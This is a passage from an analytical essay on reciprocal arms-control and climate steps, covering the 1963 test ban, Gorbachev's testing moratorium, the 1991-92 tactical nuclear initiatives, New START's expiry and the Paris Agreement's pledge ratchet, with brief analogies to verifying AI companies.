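| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | No new offer |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with 5 as a private fallback | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle, number left open | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect 20% of unidentified events above a certain size, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test when they visited one, 20 inspections would give them a 20% chance of catching a country that conducted one secret test, and a 68% chance if it conducted five. With three inspections, the chances would be only 3% and 14%. Real inspectors could use intelligence to choose better sites, but Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection had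 only a very small chance of success.

American officials needed only enough risk of discovery to deter cheating. The administration considered eight to ten inspections sufficient, and Kennedy authorized his chief arms control official to settle for five. But a treaty needed the votes of Senate conservatives, who wanted a much stricter system. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

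Part of the dispute also rested on a mistake. In late 1958 US Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva experts had assumed, which meant that a ban would need more inspections. Soviet scientists rightly questioned the figures, but the analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. By mid-1962 an American research program called Vela had shown that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. Reducing the number of unexplained events from 100 to 50 a year would have roughly doubled the chance of three inspections catching a country that conducted five tests, to 28%.

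Inspection also risked exposing secrets unrelated to testing. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He had some reason to suspect spying, since Eisenhower had supported inspection partly to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Vaynman and Volpe raise a similar concern about monitoring AI.

In early 1960 the two sides came close to a modest joint research program on detecting underground tests. The program might have required nuclear explosions, and the Americans wanted to assure the Soviets that these were not secret weapons tests. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, suggested declassifying a simple bomb design for this purpose, but officials soon had second thoughts. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The summit where leaders were supposed to settle the remaining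 questions about a test ban then collapsed.

A treaty that left out underground tests would not need inspectors. American sensors had detected the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost as soon as it occurred, so the detection lag in the repeated game described earlier was close to zero. The gain from cheating was also modest, because both sides could continue testing underground.

The West had suggested versions of a treaty that would still allow underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962. James Goodby, a former American diplomat, explains that Moscow resisted partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. Both sides also knew that other countries could develop bombs underground. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests everywhere except underground, and an indefinite moratorium on underground tests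 without inspections. The Western governments had just seen one unverified moratorium collapse, and they rejected the proposal.

### The exchanges of 1963 and 1964

In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer. But he was also corresponding secretly with Kennedy and Macmillan, and the three agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on June 10 in his *American University Commencement* address (1963). He also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech* calls this pledge the speech's one new substantive proposal. It took effect immediately, and it was easy for others to check and for Kennedy to reverse.

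Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by an American president since Roosevelt. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and the Soviet Union also agreed not to test in the atmosphere during the negotiations. On June 20, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis. This was only ten days after the speech, so they had almost certainly been discussing the hotline before it.

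On July 2 Khrushchev proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. He also asked for a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which the Western governments did not want. Their negotiators arrived in Moscow in mid-July, put off discussion of the nonaggression pact and agreed on a treaty text with the Soviets by July 25. The three foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on August 5. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

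In October, after a poor Soviet harvest, Kennedy approved sales of surplus American wheat to the Soviet Union. The sale improved relations, but it also served both sides' ordinary interests, so it is weak evidence that either had become more willing to make sacrifices. Over the following months, each government announced cuts in military spending and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. The website Russia Matters describes these as unilateral steps that the two governments discussed informally beforehand but did not negotiate in detail or verify. Khrushchev called the approach "a policy of reciprocal example."

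The two governments also reduced their production of nuclear weapons material. Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, soon ordered a 25% cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors. A history in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents describes this as a challenge to other nations to do the same. On April 20, 1964, Johnson announced further cuts, bringing the total reduction to 40% for enriched uranium and 20% for plutonium, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev made a parallel announcement the same day. Hansard (1964) records Britain's decision to stop producing uranium-235 for military use at its Capenhurst plant.

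The Soviet answer was less precise. In the *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to "parallel actions" and promised to stop building two new plutonium facilities, but said he did not yet know how much uranium production would fall. The American cuts may not have been much of a sacrifice. Papers Past's *American Arsenal*, a 1963 newspaper report, reported that Washington had been secretly discussing a cutback for a year, and that a proposal for both sides to close plants had lost some of its bargaining value once this became known.

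### Whether Kennedy's initiative caused the thaw

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these events as GRIT in practice in his 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment*. The sequence has the main features of Osgood's method. Kennedy publicly announced a limited step, the Soviet Union answered with steps of its own, and both sides continued without waiting for a treaty on each point. Matthew Bunn agrees in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) and says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book.

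Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987, however, that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had only recently heard of GRIT and said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy was well placed to know the administration's plans, but Kennedy could have known about Osgood's ideas without discussing them with Bundy. Either way, the exchange could have worked as Osgood predicted even if nobody in the White House was following his method.

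A bigger problem for Etzioni's interpretation is that several other things were pushing the two governments toward an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war in October 1962. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty to the shock of that crisis and Khrushchev's need to reduce the cost of the arms race. Fear of war helps explain why both leaders wanted an agreement, but it cannot explain the timing by itself. The inspection talks failed in January 1963, three months after the crisis, and Khrushchev was still refusing a limited treaty that spring.

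Secret diplomacy explains more of the timing. Kennedy's speech could not have caused the Moscow talks, because Khrushchev had already agreed to them. The American editor Norman Cousins had met Khrushchev several times since 1962 to look for a way past the inspection dispute, and some of Cousins's language ended up in the speech. The speech may still have influenced Khrushchev's decision to accept a limited ban only three weeks later. Burr and Montford believe that the secret letters and the speech together "broke the ice."

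The split between the Soviet Union and China also worsened during those weeks. China was preparing to test its own bomb and saw the negotiations as directed against it. The American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese. Kennedy also hoped to obstruct the Chinese nuclear program, and told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, but both sides could still expect a test ban to put pressure on China. Their shared opposition to China may have contributed as much to their cooperation as any increase in trust.

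The treaty was possible perhaps mainly because neither side had to give up much. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pointed out in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue underground tests without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to test "in all environments," approved the treaty once the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. The United States also spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993 to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests.

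Andrew Kydd's theory of costly signals suggests that Moscow should have learned little from Kennedy's offer, since a hostile American government could have made it too. The speech probably made an agreement easier to reach that summer, but a single case with all these causes acting together cannot show how much it contributed. The exchange supports the claim that rivals can agree on a step that requires little sacrifice and that they can check from a distance more strongly than it supports the claim that small steps change their intentions.

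### What the treaty left alone, and why the exchanges slowed

The three original parties never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not slow the superpowers' weapons programs. Only 22 underground tests took place between 1951 and 1958, all of them American. After the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted hundreds more underground.

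Etzioni thought the exchanges began to slow as early as the autumn of 1963, partly because they were succeeding. In passages quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, he wrote that the Soviets were offering their own initiatives, and that Washington had to answer them or lose the goodwill it had created. The administration worried about raising public hopes too high, West Germany objected to further agreements, and an election year was approaching. Matthew Bunn argues that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under Johnson, and the 1964 production cuts support Bunn's argument. But these were smaller commitments than the treaty, and neither side could easily check them.

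The political conditions also changed. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, the same week China exploded its first nuclear bomb. Johnson and the new Soviet leaders were later prepared to announce a summit on limiting missiles, but the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 stopped the announcement.

The obvious next step on nuclear testing was to ban underground explosions, but the United States still insisted on inspections for such a ban. Soviet leaders maintained that their own seismic equipment was enough. After the treaty, they withdrew even their offer of two or three inspections a year, according to a government history released by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Governments did not sign a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

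## Unanswered and answered nuclear steps from 1985 to the end of New START

Underground testing continued for decades after the 1963 treaty. In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader four months earlier, tried to end it. He announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop all nuclear explosions on August 6, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would make the pause permanent if the United States joined. The United States did not join. When President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, Gorbachev responded within eight days.

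### Nineteen months without an American pause

Gorbachev extended the moratorium four times. Time reported that he wrote to President Reagan on December 5, 1985, offering to let American inspectors resolve questions about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the next American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The United States tested in April, but he still renewed the moratorium.

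The White House gave its reasons for refusing in a December statement (Reagan Library, 1985). Officials recalled that the Soviet Union had broken the previous moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. They also argued that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Inspections could have eased the first concern but not the second. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* noted that by August 1986 American officials also wanted to test parts of Reagan's planned missile defense system.

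Reagan had made his own offer, inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the yield, or explosive power, of an American test with any instruments they liked. The Soviet government did not accept. Each side had offered a step that suited its own policy and declined the other's. Osgood advised governments to let the rival choose how to respond, but Gorbachev would accept only a matching halt to testing.

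The pause set the Soviet Union back less than its length suggests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) counts 61 Soviet and 62 American underground explosions from 1984 through 1987. The Soviets therefore carried out almost as many tests in the about 29 months outside the pause as the Americans did in all 48.

In a secret memo of December 1986, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), five Soviet officials counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that further abstention might harm Soviet security. They wanted to hold the number of tests in 1987 to roughly the earlier level to keep the goodwill the pause had earned abroad. They also wanted to time the announcement for the end of the week, when Western media gave world events the fullest coverage.

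The Soviet government then announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. A White House spokesman dismissed the decision as irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*. The United States tested on February 3 and the Soviet Union three weeks later, according to *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987), which argues for continued American testing.

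By the standard of costly signals, Washington could not learn much from the moratorium. A Soviet government that wanted a test ban would have paused testing, but so would a hostile one that wanted to embarrass Reagan and could run the missed tests later.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Private Americans did respond. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. By late summer, NRDC's scientists were running seismometers at three places near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimates the cost of the first year at $2.4 million. The permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, were meant to detect explosions at the site as small as a few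 tons, a thousandth of the size that the Geneva experts of 1958 had designed their network to detect.

Both governments limited what the scientists could do. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project on July 9, in the resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), and told its propaganda department to publicize it. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test range only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. The seismologists did not go. In February 1987, just before Soviet testing resumed, Soviet officials ordered the Americans in Kazakhstan to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to The Press' *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The stations could confirm that no tests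 were taking place at the site only for as long as the host allowed, and outside assessors in AI companies have the same weakness.

Even so, the project made it harder to argue that Moscow would never accept monitoring on Soviet soil. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC credits its project with persuading key moderates, though it has an interest in believing this. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October.

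Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was by then a pretext, and that the real obstacle was Washington's wish to keep testing. Paine worked for NRDC, but their evidence is strong. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. It preferred CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. CORRTEX requires the host's cooperation in advance, so it cannot catch a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a test ban saw such limitations as virtues.

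CORRTEX also embarrassed its supporters. At a joint demonstration in Nevada in 1988, it measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit both countries had agreed to observe. Distant Soviet seismometers, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, measured the same explosion at 140 kilotons.

The monitoring continued after the moratorium ended. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a joint seismic program with the Soviet Academy, and by the early 1990s they planned about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union. Gorbachev declared a second unilateral moratorium in October 1991. His offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Cold War had ended, and this time others followed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, kept to the moratorium, France joined in April 1992, and that autumn Congress imposed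 a nine-month halt on American tests. Congress also ruled out American testing after 1996 unless another country tested.

### From the moratorium to missile and troop cuts

The moratorium failed to stop American tests, but it may have helped prepare the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and the Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, according to the Center for History and New Media.

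The best evidence for a connection is the change in Soviet policy on inspection. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but the INF Treaty allowed inspectors into missile bases and stationed them outside a factory in each country. Gorbachev's letter of December 1985 and the stations in Kazakhstan were early moves toward accepting inspection. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine describe making the treaty as a matter of accepting vulnerability.

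The timing suggests that the pause contributed little. The breakthrough came on February 28, 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any INF agreement also restrict Reagan's missile defense program. The Soviets had resumed testing two days earlier, which evidently did not prevent it. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that after the moratorium failed, Moscow's main concern in the testing talks had been "not to offend" Washington, because it wanted other agreements more.

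Those agreements required much larger Soviet sacrifices. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* points to the Oka, one of the Soviet military's most advanced missiles, which Gorbachev gave up although his own side put its range below the treaty's lower limit. In December 1988, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

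The United States was slow to respond to many of these offers. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down," according to the National Security Archive, although some of his advisers wanted to call it a publicity stunt. During the INF negotiations, Gorbachev also offered to cut conventional forces in Europe by 25%. According to the archive's collection on the treaty (National Security Archive, 2019), political struggles within the administration kept the United States from responding.

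### Did the steps build trust, or did the Soviet Union have to retreat?

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd uses his theory of costly signals to explain why Western governments came to trust Gorbachev. He argues that Gorbachev took steps an expansionist leader would have refused, and that these eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers. The troop cuts fit this account well, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed its tank divisions in East Germany, while one that only feared an attack could spare some of them. The INF Treaty was also a costly signal, since the Soviets gave up far more missiles than the Americans did.

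However, a model of this kind can fit many patterns of behavior, so a history that fits it supports it only modestly. There are also simpler explanations. Military spending was straining a weak economy, and Gorbachev needed money and calm for his reforms. In January 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* similarly suggested that the troop cuts would give Moscow time to recover and deprive the West of its enemy. The historian Vladislav Zubok emphasizes a change of aims. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, he argues that fear of nuclear disaster was an important motive for the new Soviet leaders, and that the worldwide antinuclear movement influenced them.

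Economic decline cannot be the whole explanation, because poor countries can keep arming, as North Korea has. It also does not explain how Washington came to believe that Soviet intentions had changed. Kydd's theory addresses how that belief formed but not why Soviet intentions changed, so he and Zubok could both be right.

If the Soviet government had already changed its aims when Gorbachev began his initiatives, the case offers limited encouragement to advocates of small steps. The initiatives let his government prove that its aims had changed. American reciprocity can hardly have caused the change, since Gorbachev made his first offers before Washington had given him much in return. A rival that still wanted to win would have had no reason to make the same sacrifices.

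One case cannot establish whether great powers usually respond to cooperation. Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked for a pattern in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used events data, in which researchers score each reported action by one government toward another from hostile to cooperative. Their statistical method, vector autoregression, estimates how well past behavior predicts present behavior. In its simplest form, with only two countries and one earlier period, the equation is

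*C*ₜ = *aC*ₜ₋₁ + *bR*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *C*ₜ is how cooperatively one country treats its rival in period *t*, *R*ₜ₋₁ is how the rival treated it in the previous period, and *e*ₜ is what the equation leaves unexplained. If *b* is positive, the country tends to return cooperation and hostility in kind. If *a* is large, the country mostly continues as before (policy inertia).

Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the three countries, and describe the improvement in their relations as "two steps forward, one step back." They also studied six initiatives in detail, including Gorbachev's moratorium. Their result is evidence against the view that rivals ignore each other's gestures. But a positive *b* does not prove that one government was responding to the other, because a shared event such as a war scare could affect one before the other. An average over four decades of mostly minor events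 is also weak evidence of whether a rival would respond to an offer with much more at stake.

Other research is less encouraging. Tit for tat won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in 1980, the second against 62 other strategies. But that same year, Dina Zinnes found only mixed evidence that states behave this way. In *Reciprocity in International Studies*, Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) still treat this gap between experiments and diplomacy as an open puzzle.

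### The exchange of 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 come closer to Osgood's method than any other exchange of the period. They mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which armies and navies would use on or near a battlefield. No treaty limited these weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017).

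| Date | Leader | Main pledges on tactical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| September 27, 1991 | Bush | Bring home all ground-launched short-range weapons and destroy the whole stock; take tactical weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in normal circumstances |
| October 5, 1991 | Gorbachev | Eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; move naval and air-defense warheads to central storage |
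| January 29, 1992 | Yeltsin | Eliminate a third of sea-based weapons, half of air-defense warheads and half of air-launched weapons; store the other half of the air-launched weapons pending a matching American step |

The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1, 1992. The Soviet Union broke up days later, but all three kept the promise. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the initiatives led both sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 weapons from service.

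The two governments could act so quickly partly because they did not need a treaty. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) recommends this approach when formal negotiations are stuck. Both leaders also had a pressing reason to act, because Soviet authority was collapsing after a failed coup in August 1991. Bush worried about who would control the weapons, and Moscow had just as much reason to bring them back to Russia. The exchange therefore shows how quickly two governments can move when they want the same thing, but it is weaker evidence that Bush's first step persuaded a reluctant rival.

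Moving this quickly meant going without verification. Neither side gave the other a right to inspect anything, and outsiders did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had to begin with. Estimates for 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a gap about five times the roughly 1,850 tactical weapons that Russia still had in 2017. Without a reliable starting figure, nobody outside Russia could calculate how many weapons it had destroyed.

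In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not accounted for the elimination of its artillery shells, mines and several other kinds of weapon. Two years later a Russian general said that the army had given up all its tactical weapons and that the air force had cut its own by 50%, but he offered no way to check this. The State Department did not repeat its complaint in its 2017 compliance report.

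The exchange also went no further. In 1997 the two governments agreed to explore more measures on tactical weapons, but this produced no result. By 2005 Russia was refusing to discuss the matter until the United States removed its remaining nuclear bombs from Europe, which Bush's pledges had not covered.

### How the limits ended

The INF Treaty had far more thorough verification, but it ended too. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and it withdrew in August 2019.

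This left New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to stay within the limits. The United States reciprocated by withholding its own data.

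In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer resembled Gorbachev's moratorium. It was easy to reverse, and it required little sacrifice because Russia said it was already within the limits. It was also harder to check than a test ban. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors had been able to check.

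President Trump said in October 2025 that the offer sounded like a good idea, but he did not accept it, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), writes that the administration made no attempt to negotiate a successor before then. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. The demand has a strategic logic, because a limit that allows enough weapons to deter one rival may allow too few to deter two. But it also made a simple exchange between two countries depend on a third, which has a much smaller arsenal and had long refused to join such talks.

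Six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good," 2026) that the two governments were not discussing a replacement and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On September 28 the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday," according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally regretted that nobody had taken up Putin's offer, the Russian state outlet Sputnik International reported in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). A few days later the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible,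 according to *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) from RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet.

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear weapons as a group of three for the first time in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no limits. Kimball points out that their countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia work on a successor to New START. In early December, no negotiations on limits were under way.

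## The Paris Agreement's rising climate pledges

The nuclear exchanges involved two or three governments at a time, while climate diplomats have tried gradual commitments with nearly 200. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on it but faces no penalty for falling short, a system known as pledge and review. Every five years, each country should replace its target with a stronger one, and a rule called a ratchet requires the new target to be at least as demanding as the last. Most countries still take part, but their latest pledges have hardly changed how much warming scientists expect.

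### How the agreement works

Article 2 sets the goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement relies on the following provisions rather than dividing the necessary cuts among countries.

| Article | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Each country must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and take measures aimed at meeting it | The country chooses the content, and meeting the pledge is not a legal duty |
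| 4.3 | Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last | Nobody has the authority to reject a weak pledge |
| 4.9 | Countries submit a new pledge every five years | A late country pays no penalty |
| 13 | Countries report their emissions and progress under common rules, and experts review the reports | The experts do not judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough |
| 14 | A "global stocktake" assesses collective progress every five years, starting in 2023 | It does not grade individual countries |
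| 15 | A committee helps countries comply, in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way | It cannot impose sanctions |
| 28 | After the first three years, a country can leave on one year's notice | Leaving carries no penalty |

Treaties normally use "shall" for a legal duty. In Article 4.3, the negotiators wrote that each country's new pledge "will" go beyond its last one, so the increase is closer to a shared expectation than to an enforceable rule.

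The reporting system is working reasonably well. By November 2026 countries had filed 140 first reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision for that month's UN climate conference in Türkiye. Governments therefore know much more about each other's emissions than the US government knew about Soviet tactical warheads.

Paris Agreement pledges are not strictly reciprocal. Some countries make conditional pledges, but the condition is usually outside support, such as money from richer countries. A government that cuts its emissions has no assurance that any other government will cut its own in response.

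### What ten years of pledges have changed

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). Türkiye's draft decision uses a starting point of "more than 4°C," which some projections gave and which makes the progress since then look larger.

According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), UNEP's October 2026 report projects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if countries do everything they have pledged, and 2.8°C under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a group of independent analysts, gives similar figures of 2.6°C if countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 2.7°C under current policies. If governments also met every long-term promise, such as reaching net-zero emissions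 by mid-century, warming would be 1.9°C.

The pledges fall far short of what the goals require. If countries carried them out in full, emissions would be 11–15% lower in 2035 than in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The most ambitious path still available requires a 45% cut, and even then warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling back to 1.5°C. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The UN's climate secretariat separately estimated that the pledges would cut emissions by only 6% by 2035, a tenth of what limiting warming to 1.5°C would take, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

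The latest round of pledges, with targets for 2035, also started late. Only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline of February 10, 2025 (Dunne, 2025, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*). Those that missed it produced 83% of global emissions. By the end of September, 60 parties had submitted or announced new targets, and by November 18, 2026, 167 had submitted them. Governments evidently still want to take part, even if they submit late.

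The new pledges made little difference to projected warming. UNEP's projections fell by about 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but a third of this came from changes in method, and the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. This left roughly 0.1°C for the new pledges and updated policy projections together, and UNEP concluded that the pledges had "barely moved the needle." After nearly all the pledges were in, Climate Action Tracker's projection based on 2030 and 2035 targets was 2.6°C, the same as a year earlier. Its analysts say collective climate action has stalled for five years.

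### Two American withdrawals

The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the waiting periods in Article 28 delayed it until November 4, 2020. President Biden brought the country back on February 19, 2021, after 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

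The agreement survived both American withdrawals. No other country left during the first, and Nicaragua and Syria joined within months of Trump's announcement. More than 150 countries submitted their 2035 pledges after he ordered the second. A strict tit-for-tat player would have responded to American defection by defecting too, but most governments kept making pledges. This made the agreement resilient, but it also meant the United States lost little by leaving.

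The second withdrawal reduced the emissions cut that countries had collectively pledged for 2035 from 12–15% below 2019 levels to 9–11%, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. Both figures are based on pledged cuts, which the United States might not have made. The Biden administration had pledged to cut emissions to 61% below their 2005 level by 2035, but the country had achieved only a 17% cut, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming*.

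American emissions have also started to rise. ABC News reported that they increased by 133 million tons in 2025, about 70% of the total increase among the 124 countries whose emissions grew. UNEP attributes the American increase to higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. The withdrawal may not have caused either, since the same government also changed its domestic energy policies.

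### Pledges and cheaper technology

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but not entirely because of the pledges. Solar panel prices had already dropped steeply by then, helped by German subsidies and large-scale Chinese manufacturing. Since then, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected. Part of the improvement therefore comes from correcting 2015 forecasts that were too pessimistic about technology.

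UNEP says there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and it credits the agreement with a key role in lower projections and the growth of renewable energy. This is plausible, because a national target can lead to subsidies that expand the market for solar panels and make them cheaper for everyone. But some governments would have bought cheap solar power without a pledge. UNEP's projections do not separate the agreement's effect from what would have happened anyway, and nobody can observe the same decade without the agreement.

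Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to the summary reproduced by Desdemona Despair. The slowdown coincides with the agreement but also with cheaper renewable energy, so the data do not show whether the agreement caused it. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tons in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion in 124 others. All of these countries faced the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why only some cut emissions.

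Keeping every pledge would lower UNEP's warming projection by just 0.2°C compared with current policies, and Climate Action Tracker's by 0.1°C if we count only the targets for 2030 and 2035. Many governments have therefore promised little more than they are already on course to do, which suggests that the newest pledges require few additional sacrifices. Some current policies may exist because of earlier pledges, so the small difference doesn't prove that the agreement has had no effect.

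### Why a ratchet can lower the first offer

A rule against weakening a commitment gives a cautious government a reason to start with a weak one. Suppose a government gains 1 from each unit of emissions it cuts, through cleaner air and international goodwill, and that cutting *x* units costs *x*²/2. Without the rule, its best pledge today is 1 unit. By the next round, the cost is equally likely to have halved or doubled. The best second pledge will be 2 units if the cost has halved and 0.5 if it has doubled.

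With a ratchet, a government that pledges 1 unit today can't go down to 0.5 later. It therefore chooses its first pledge, *x*, by considering both its payoff today, *x* − *x*²/2, and a 50% chance of earning *x* − *x*² in the next round. The sum *x* − *x*²/2 + ½(*x* − *x*²) is highest at *x* = 0.75.

| | First pledge | Second pledge if costs halve | Second pledge if costs double | Expected total |
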